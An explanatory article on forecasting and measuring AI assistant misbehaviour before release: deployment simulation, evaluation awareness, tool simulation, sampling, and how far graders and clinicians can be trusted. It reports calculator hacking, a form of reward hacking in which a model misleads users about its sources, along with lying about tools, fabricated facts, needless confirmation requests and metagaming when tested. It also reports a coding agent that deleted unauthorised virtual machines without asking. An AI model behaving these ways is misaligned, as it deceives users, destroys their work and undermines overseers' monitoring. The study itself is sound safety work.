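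OpenAI's hard prompts are drawn from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and failure rates on them are far higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed answers to 16.9% of the hard prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence, at 110 and 14 per 100,000 replies. The hard-prompt rate was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so a developer can't estimate real rates by dividing hard-prompt rates by a fixed number.

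### The five steps

1. **Sample conversation openings.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. **Generate the next reply.** The candidate answers the last message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Look for new kinds of misbehaviour.** An automated audit searches the replies for faults that aren't yet on the developer's list.
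4. **Freeze the grading and record forecasts.** The developer adds any new fault to the list and fixes the grader model's instructions for each one. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. **Check the forecasts after release.** The same graders, with the same instructions, judge real conversations with the new model.

Suppose a parent asked the old assistant about a newborn's fever, got an answer, and then wrote that the baby was hard to wake. The developer keeps all three messages and has the candidate answer the last one, so the candidate continues from the old assistant's advice instead of its own, and nobody responds to what it writes. Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That is reassuring about average behavior, but less so about long conversations, such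 as one where a man with chest pain argues for 40 messages.

A simulation that stops after one reply also leaves out the user's reaction, which can help reveal faults. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to find unknown faults from the way users respond.

### What OpenAI forecast and what happened

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A grader model checked them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

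The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly recorded its forecasts and scoring rules in advance. It filed the first set on March 6, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't have influenced the forecasts, but the revised forecasts came too late to inform the release decision.

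The best-known result covers the 13 cases, across three transitions from one model to the next, in which the real rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the results showed no sign of a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right about 9 of the 10 changes and the hard prompts about 7. Because a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change a lot, the results for all 27 comparisons also matter. The simulation was right in 20 of them and the hard prompts in 16.

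Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×, meaning that a typical forecast was one and a half times too high or too low, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. This selection of GPT-5.4 results, all per 100,000 replies, includes some of the best and worst forecasts:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
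| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that emotional reliance would fall slightly, but reliance rose 2.5-fold.

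A developer could skip all this work and assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. To compare the two approaches, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the forecast rate, $N$ is the number of real replies and $K$ is the number with the fault. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither approach were really better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The near-perfect forecast for lying about tools and the bad one for fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

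The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when "no change" is nearly right. They also used each category's history to convert hard-prompt scores into rates, and the simulation beat those estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). However, they corrected errors in both comparisons after seeing the outcomes, and they caution against treating that result as confirmation. The forecasts filed before release had no statistically significant advantage over either alternative.

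The health assistant's developer had allowed for a failure rate 25% higher in real use than in tests. A median error of 1.5× suggests this is too little. If the developer allows for a rate 50% higher, the upper confidence bound must be below about 0.53 in 1,000, which takes about 5,600 conversations without a failure instead of 4,680. Replay makes the extra conversations easy to find, but someone still has to grade them. The error for calculator hacking was too large for any sensible margin to cover.

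### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. If a user asked for 17% of £64, for example, the model might type the calculation into its web browser tool and then behave as if it had searched for something. The answer could be right, but the user would be misled about where it came from. A parent who asked about a child's dose might believe the assistant had checked a medical source when it had only multiplied two numbers. OpenAI calls this a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but isn't what its developers wanted.

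The audit of simulated conversations would have caught the habit before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence that the method can find unlisted faults, because they tested it on one fairly common behaviour they already knew about. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. They assumed the audit would always notice a behaviour that occurred ten times, and in a sample that large, any behaviour occurring at least 3 times in 100,000 replies should have appeared at least that often.

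Knowing about calculator hacking didn't help them forecast its rate. They expected it to almost disappear in GPT-5.4, and it tripled. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and split the error in two:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed rate}} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{\text{observed rate}}$$

$r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. The first fraction on the right side of the equation measures the effect of changing the conversations, since the model and the replay setup stay the same. The second fraction measures the effect of the replay environment. The model is answering the kind of conversations it really had, so any difference must come from the way the team ran it.

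The replay environment was the main cause of the calculator hacking error and most other large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The team suspects the main fault was generating replies with different software from the live product's, and says it has since fixed this. If the team is right, the worst errors came from an engineering problem, which is better news than unpredictable changes in user behaviour. Data from later releases is needed to tell whether the fix worked.

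A developer can check the replay environment before release by having the current model answer its own past conversations again. If the current health assistant seriously fails in 9 of every 10,000 real conversations but only 3 of every 10,000 replayed ones, the replay understates serious failures, and the developer shouldn't trust a reassuring forecast for the candidate model.

The choice of conversations also matters. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have been better. For a health assistant, questions from July could poorly predict what people ask during flu season.

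### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test, or its reasoning about being in one. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves otherwise. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested GPT-6 Astra and said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way because of the model's higher evaluation awareness.

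Real conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. To check this, Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, replays of such conversations by the same model, and traditional tests, including coding tasks, competition mathematics and scenarios designed to elicit scheming. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 assessed whether each finished conversation was a test. Other monitors searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements about being in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

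| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

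These results support the method because a model that sees no sign of a test is less able to change its behavior for one. They don't prove that the model behaves identically in a simulation and in real use. GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, whereas a candidate has to continue conversations containing another model's replies, and a more capable candidate may notice things that GPT-5.2 missed. The monitors can detect only what the model writes in its reasoning. The average could also hide differences in the few conversations that matter most. If the simulated health conversations looked artificial because the search tool returned odd results, the overall figure of 5.1% would hardly change.

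Behaviour can also differ for reasons unrelated to test awareness. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, apparently because of the replay software.

The comparison with traditional tests may also overstate the method's advantage for OpenAI. It didn't include the hard prompts, and OpenAI says many of its usual tests come from real traffic and don't have this problem.

### Replaying work with tools

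A model that uses tools can do real damage during a replay. If a user once asked a coding agent to tidy a database, the developer can't run an untested candidate on the same database, which has probably changed since then anyway. Deployment simulation therefore uses another model to simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulating model four aids:

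- the original conversation, so that an identical request could get the original result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely;
- a database of past tool requests and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge model then saw the real and simulated endings of each task and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. The team had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the judge wasn't easy to fool. But a convincing tool response can still be wrong. If the health candidate searches for a drug interaction that the old assistant never looked up, the simulator may produce a plausible page with the wrong warning. The original conversation also helps less when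 the candidate takes a very different route.

OpenAI's system cards report lower figures. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published about two months before the study, the judge picked the simulated run 47.5% of the time. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, after the study, it did so 42% of the time. OpenAI used a newer model as the judge for GPT-5.6, so the judge may have improved more than the simulator.

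### What outsiders can check

No outside group appears to have repeated the main study, and none could without OpenAI's private conversation data. The company built the method, supplied the data and wrote the graders' instructions. Its researchers published unflattering results and corrected an error that had favoured their method, but these steps do not replace replication by an independent team.

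Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older ChatGPT models, whose users got free access and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had three recent models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

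Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. They found that old conversations can expose a new model's faults: GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about its real rate, even though people had written those messages long before the model existed. But the prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little such work. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

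Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults only from 3.6× to 4.0×. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, the two rankings almost matched. Since Petri tests for serious misconduct such as deception and resistance to oversight, the agreement might mean that ordinary chats can be used to predict a model's tendency towards it. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that both rankings could mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and poor judgment about when to refuse. They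 acknowledge that their judge model, which is from OpenAI, may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

### Conversations missing from the sample

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Software first removed names and other identifying information, and the team published only totals and comparisons. The team left out temporary chats (which users choose when they don't want a conversation kept), employees' chats, business accounts, Codex and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, it also left out conversations with attached files.

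These gaps could matter a great deal for the health assistant. People may prefer a temporary chat for the questions they find most frightening or embarrassing. A sample without attachments, like text-only tests, can't show whether the assistant misreads photographs. The developer could ask testers to write the missing kinds of conversation, but it would then have to guess how common each kind is.

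Past conversations also help little with new features. If the candidate can read heart-rate data from a user's watch and the old assistant couldn't, no past conversation includes that data. A better assistant may attract harder questions. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across the GPT-5 series don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

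Replaying real conversations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI's floor of 1 in 200,000 messages is closer to the health limit of 1 in 1,000 than it looks, because only 2% of conversations are high-stakes health conversations. A failure confined to those conversations would reach the floor if it occurred in 1 in 4,000 of them. In a random sample of 200,000 conversations, a candidate exactly at the health limit would fail about four times. The developer can replay a larger share of health conversations and correct for the imbalance, or forecast rarer failures from the most dangerous answers it finds. Neither method helps if nothing in the sample resembles the conversation that causes the failure.

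### Use in later releases

OpenAI began using simulation forecasts in its system cards before it published the study. In April 2026, it estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy without its other protections, but described the method as "still experimental" and sometimes significantly biased.

By July, OpenAI was more confident. It compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that any fault in the replay would affect both. It forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content didn't materially change the model's risk. The evidence for individual changes was fairly weak, because OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and didn't adjust for testing many categories. With 20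 categories, that could produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for dishonesty and similar faults. This suggests that the environment had improved, at least for disallowed content. But OpenAI couldn't complete the fifth step, a fair check of its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer can avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old simulation until it has checked the forecasts.

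The forecast for coding agents was partly checked against real use. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would act in seriously unwanted ways more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and deleted working files. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that such behaviour remained rare and that users should supervise long tasks.

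OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra and got about half as many high-severity flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI also reported a decrease in Astra's monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. The graders for dishonesty rely partly on that reasoning, so flags could have fallen partly because misconduct became harder to detect. Running the same graders on real conversations after release wouldn't show whether this had happened, because they would miss the same kinds of misconduct.

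## Which outputs should people read, and how should they be sampled?

If a team has time to read 3,000 of the volunteers' 100,000 conversations and picks them at random, about 60 will be high-stakes health conversations, and most of the others will be about things like recipes, emails and homework. Even if doctors found nothing wrong in the 60, the upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures would be about 4.9%, nearly 50 times the limit. Some dangerous situations are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random 3,000 messages would include one or two of the first kind and probably none of the second.

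### Reading more where the harm would be worse

In *stratified sampling*, the developer sorts conversations into groups before anyone reads them, then decides how many to read from each. Suppose reviewers divide their 3,000 readings as follows and count every breach of the assistant's written policy, most of them minor:

| Group | Share of traffic | Read | Breaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes health | 2% | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |
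| Other sensitive topics, such as debt or divorce | 8% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Everything else | 90% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |

To recover the overall rate, the developer weights each group's rate by its share of traffic:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h \hat{p}_h$$

Here $W_h$ is group $h$'s share of all conversations and $\hat{p}_h$ is the rate that reviewers found in that group. The result is 0.02 × 2% + 0.08 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.3%.

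If the developer divides 41 breaches by 3,000 readings without applying the weights, it gets 1.4%, more than four times the weighted estimate. Leaving out the weights can also distort comparisons between versions. Suppose reviewers of the next version read only 500 health conversations and 1,500 everyday ones, and find the same breach rate in each group as before. They would count 23 breaches, or 0.8%, and the model would seem to have improved by nearly half when it hadn't changed.

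The weighted figure depends heavily on the single breach found among everyday conversations, which contributes 0.18 of the 0.3 percentage points. If reviewers had happened to miss it, the estimate would have been 0.12%. A developer that mainly wants an overall rate should therefore read more everyday conversations. In the example, however, the limit applies to health conversations, so it makes sense to read mostly those.

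Usually a model sorts the conversations, and it makes mistakes. A message like "she's been so sleepy since Tuesday, any tips for keeping her up for feeds?" could easily end up with the everyday parenting questions. If the sorter misplaces one in ten high-stakes health conversations, 200 of them go into a group where reviewers read about 1 conversation in 180. The sorter should put doubtful cases in the health group, even though doctors will then read some harmless ones.

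### Letting a grader choose what people read

A developer can also have a model grader check every response and ask people to read the ones it flags. Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 responses are failures, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the good responses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 |
| Good responses | about 500 | about 99,400 |

Reviewers now have about 590 responses to read instead of 100,000, and 90 of them are real failures. The other 500 or so are false alarms, but even a good grader can produce that many when failures are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where an accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

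The share of flagged responses, 0.59%, is nearly six times the true failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from 1978. In the terms of this example, it is

$$p = \frac{f - a}{s - a}$$

where $f$ is the share of responses flagged, $s$ is the share of failures the grader catches and $a$ is the share of good responses it wrongly flags. With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.1% again.

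When failures are rare, a small error in the grader's false-positive rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.55% of good responses instead of 0.5%, the same number of flags would imply a true failure rate of only 0.04%. Developers can avoid this problem by having reviewers read every flagged response to see which flags are false, but the reviewers still won't see the failures the grader missed.

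To estimate how much the grader misses, the developer can test it on responses that doctors have already judged dangerous. If it catches 90 out of 100, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 84% of failures like these, slightly more than the 80% allowed for in the safety margin. Other failures may be harder to catch, though, because these 100 are all ones that somebody noticed.

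Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader. In one of their illustrations, about 200 human-labelled examples give an interval 10 percentage points wide for the estimated accuracy. That may be enough to compare the general quality of two chatbots, but it is 100 times the health limit.

A real grader can be much worse than the invented one. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions about whether a response contained a given kind of harm. People found harm in 146 cases. The grader missed 76 of these and raised 233 false alarms. It still matched the human labels 93% of the time, but a grader that never flagged anything would have matched 97%. In 63 of the 76 misses, the harmful material was presented as education or explanation, which is also how a health assistant usually writes.

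### Reading what the grader passed

Somebody also has to read a random sample of the responses that the grader didn't flag. In the example, about 99,400 responses are unflagged and 10 of them are failures, so a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including even one failure. This is a poor way to find the last few failures, but it can reveal that the grader is missing many. If the grader had learned the same outdated advice about fevers as the candidate, there might be 500 unflagged failures. A sample of 1,000 would then contain about five on average, with a more than 99% chance of containing at least one.

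If reviewers find no failures in the 1,000 sampled responses, the grader could still have missed up to about 300, because the upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged responses would be 0.3%. The developer can have doctors read all 2,000 of the programme's high-stakes health conversations instead of relying on the grader. At five minutes each, that takes about 170 hours. After full release there would be 200,000 of these conversations a month, far too many to read.

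Reviewers can find more missed failures if the grader scores each response and they concentrate on those just below the cut-off. Suppose 6 of the 10 missed failures are among the 2,000 responses in that range. Reading a random half of those responses gives a 98% chance of finding at least one failure. Each failure found there counts as two in the estimated total, because reviewers read only half the responses. This is a form of *importance sampling*, which samples likely failures more often and weights the results to correct for this. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines it with stratified sampling to protect against misleading scores. The developer should still read some low-scoring responses, because the grader may have scored some failures far too low.

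Graders also differ in the kind of mistake they make. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested whether models could spot violations of human rights principles. Grok, Gemini and a model called Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 14 to 1 with one set of instructions and 20 to 1 with another. Its safety filter also refused to judge many of the violating responses. A developer should have a person read any output that a grader refuses to judge, because counting these refusals as passes would hide some of the worst outputs.

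If the grader is reliable on some topics and not on others, people should read more outputs on the topics where it is unreliable. This can reduce the number of human reviews needed, though the reduction can be modest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports a calculated reduction of up to 12.9%, compared with reading the same share of every group.

### What the reviewer sees and decides

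A reviewer needs to see the whole conversation up to the response, along with any search results the assistant relied on. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 doctors made on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree about a response, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation was specific to the case.

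Reviewers should not see which model wrote the response, whether the grader flagged it or what other reviewers thought. If they review only flagged responses, they will expect to find something wrong, so the developer should mix in unflagged ones. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers, checked its model grader by having ten clinicians review 30 conversations, with three independent reviewers for each. The clinicians had to identify the messages that supported their ratings, and they saw the grader's verdict only after giving their own.

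The rating scale should distinguish a broken rule from a response that is likely to hurt someone. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of 90 simulated conversations, most with users at some risk of suicide. Clinicians rated five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, or high potential for harm. A robotic or repetitive reply got the middle rating, while failing to offer crisis resources when the user needed them got the worst. The most serious fault determined the rating, so a warm tone couldn't make up for a missed warning sign.

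For the health assistant, reviewers could answer two questions about each response:

| Response | Does it break the written policy? | Is serious harm likely if the user relies on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a man with a runny nose that he has a cold, though the policy forbids diagnosis | Yes | No |
| Tells a parent that a newborn's fever can wait until morning | Yes | Yes |
| Tells someone with type 1 diabetes who keeps vomiting to rest and drink water, which no rule covers | No | Yes |

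The answers about the newborn and the diabetic count as serious failures under the limit of 1 in 1,000. The developer also has to add a rule for cases like the diabetic's, because a grader following the current policy would pass that answer.

If reviewers already score the severity of harm, a few concrete descriptions of harm are probably more useful than a second five-point scale for its likelihood. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored both severity and likelihood for 360 responses about mental health. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.914, so the second question added little.

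### When reviewers disagree

If two doctors rate each answer independently, the developer can measure how often they disagree. The percentage of matching ratings is easy to understand but misleading when failures are rare. Suppose each doctor calls 20 of 1,000 answers dangerous, but they agree on only 10 of these. Their ratings match on 98% of the answers, but they disagree about 20 of the 30 that at least one of them called dangerous.

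*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the doctors assigned the same number of each rating at random. In the example $p_e$ is 96.1%, so kappa is about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) gives the usual labels, under which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that also works with more than two raters.

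The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study agreed with an alpha of 0.77, above the study's 0.70 threshold for reliability. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists agreed much less, even after training together for 90 minutes. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between responses. Their disagreement was among the highest for suicide and self-harm, where a developer most needs a clear answer.

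The questions raters answered may explain much of the gap in agreement. Bentley and colleagues broke their scale into 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Jafari and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and boundaries. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 for boundaries because they wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be a therapist. But the clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study also worked for the same company and got feedback during the study, so their agreement may partly reflect shared habits.

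Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that no expert holds, and that developers should preserve the disagreement. They have a point about training a model, but a release decision must be yes or no. The developer should decide whether the assistant must say it is an AI, and write that into the policy instead of leaving it to each reviewer.

Reviewers will still disagree about some responses. Bentley and colleagues used the majority rating of their three clinicians, and a psychologist's rating settled the one case in which all three differed. Of 450 ratings, 336 were unanimous. Majority voting is riskier for the health assistant, because the one doctor who objects may be the only one who knows about the danger. A safer rule is to send any response that one reviewer calls dangerous to a specialist who hasn't seen the earlier ratings. The developer has to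 set this rule before the test, because if its plan allows no serious failures in 5,600 conversations, a single disputed answer can decide whether the candidate passes.

General doctors can probably judge most health conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that it mattered whether doctors were judging cases in their own specialty, but this is a weak test because they had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor was assigned. A question about drug doses for a premature baby should still go to someone who prescribes them.

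### What clinicians found in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI reported a large review of this kind in October 2025, after updating GPT-5. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and compared the updated model with GPT-4o. OpenAI also used automated graders to compare the updated model with the previous GPT-5 on separate sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic.

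| Topic | Responses rated by clinicians | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Acceptable according to the automated grader, previous GPT-5 → update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 507 | 42% | 50% → 97% |

Both methods showed improvement, but the figures don't confirm each other because the test cases and the older models were different. OpenAI reported the clinicians' results only as relative reductions, so a 39% reduction could mean that undesired responses fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 5% to about 3%. These hard cases also don't represent ordinary use.

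The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If they considered about half the responses undesirable, their kappa would be roughly 0.4 to 0.5. This much disagreement matters less when comparing two models than when claiming that fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses were dangerous.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) described a later review based on representative health conversations. Doctors wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel then compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the doctors and the older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI did not report the failure rates or how much the raters agreed.

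An independent test earlier in 2026 gave a more worrying result. According to NDTV, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published it in *Nature Medicine* in February. They tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, with 60 invented cases in 16 variations each. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that the service recommended delayed care in 52% of true emergencies. Doctors had set the correct urgency of each case using published guidelines, so the result didn't depend on whether a reviewer liked the answer. The test cases were not a sample of real use, and the product was different from GPT-5.5 Instant, so both findings could be accurate. In some cases the service identified a warning sign in its explanation but still advised waiting, so a reviewer who skimmed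 the explanation might have passed the response.

### How well do graders match experts?

Several recent studies found that a model grader agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Bentley and colleagues found an alpha of 0.81 between the grader and the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians. In *K-Bench* (2026), another test of high-risk mental health conversations, clinicians agreed on 89.4% of 22,816 comparisons, and the grader was more consistent with their consensus than they were with each other.

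However, a consensus is easier to match than one person's opinion because it removes individual errors. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) made a fairer comparison, using 488 ratings by 27 clinicians. The grader's ratings correlated slightly better with an individual clinician's (0.49) than two clinicians' ratings did with each other (0.41), but neither correlation is high.

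Other results are less favourable. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, checked its graders on 52 English cases. Their agreement with doctors scored about 0.67, compared with 0.73 for agreement between doctors. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a grader agreed with two experts, separately and together, on 78% to 87% of counselling responses, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

*SAFE-Teen* shows how a high average can hide the cases that matter. The grader matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 judgments, but most of these were about whether a safety criterion applied to the conversation, such as whether a criterion on eating disorders was relevant. For the 58 judgments about how well the chatbot had responded, alpha was 0.66. With so few cases, the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

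These studies support using graders to screen responses and compare models. None shows that a grader alone can establish a failure rate as low as 1 in 1,000. A developer should ask how many failures experts confirmed, and what share of those the grader caught, before considering its overall agreement with the experts.

### Harm that builds up and the privacy of users

Some harm doesn't show in any single output. A lonely volunteer might get kind, sensible answers every night for a month and gradually stop calling her sister. Jafari and colleagues point out that the consequences of mental health advice can unfold over months or years, long after a reviewer has rated it. Mock and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 20 exchanges and acknowledge that these don't capture long-term use.

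Reviewers should sample people as well as conversations. The volunteers hold about 50 conversations each, so reading everything from 40 of them would take about as much work as reading 2,000 separate conversations, and reviewers could look for changes over the four weeks. Even simple counts depend on whether reviewers count messages or users. OpenAI's 2025 report estimated that 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, but 0.15% of users showed them in a given week. At that rate, about three of the 2,000 volunteers would show signs in any week, and a random sample of 40 would probably include none of them. Reviewers would therefore have to choose some users because of earlier warning signs.

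A model can also carry warning signs between conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests spanning several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. This helps with acute danger, but slow changes in someone's life are mostly outside the transcript, so the objection is right that reading outputs can't rule them out.

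Reading a user's whole history also makes the privacy problem worse. People tell an assistant things they haven't told their families, and removing a user's name does little to hide her identity if she has described her rare illness and her job in a small town. A developer can ask volunteers for permission, restrict access to a few trained reviewers and delete the copies afterwards. Screening also greatly reduces the number of conversations people read. But a volunteer who asks about his mother's heart tablets can't consent for her. Users who refuse may also have the most sensitive conversations, so leaving them out could make the assistant look safer than it is.

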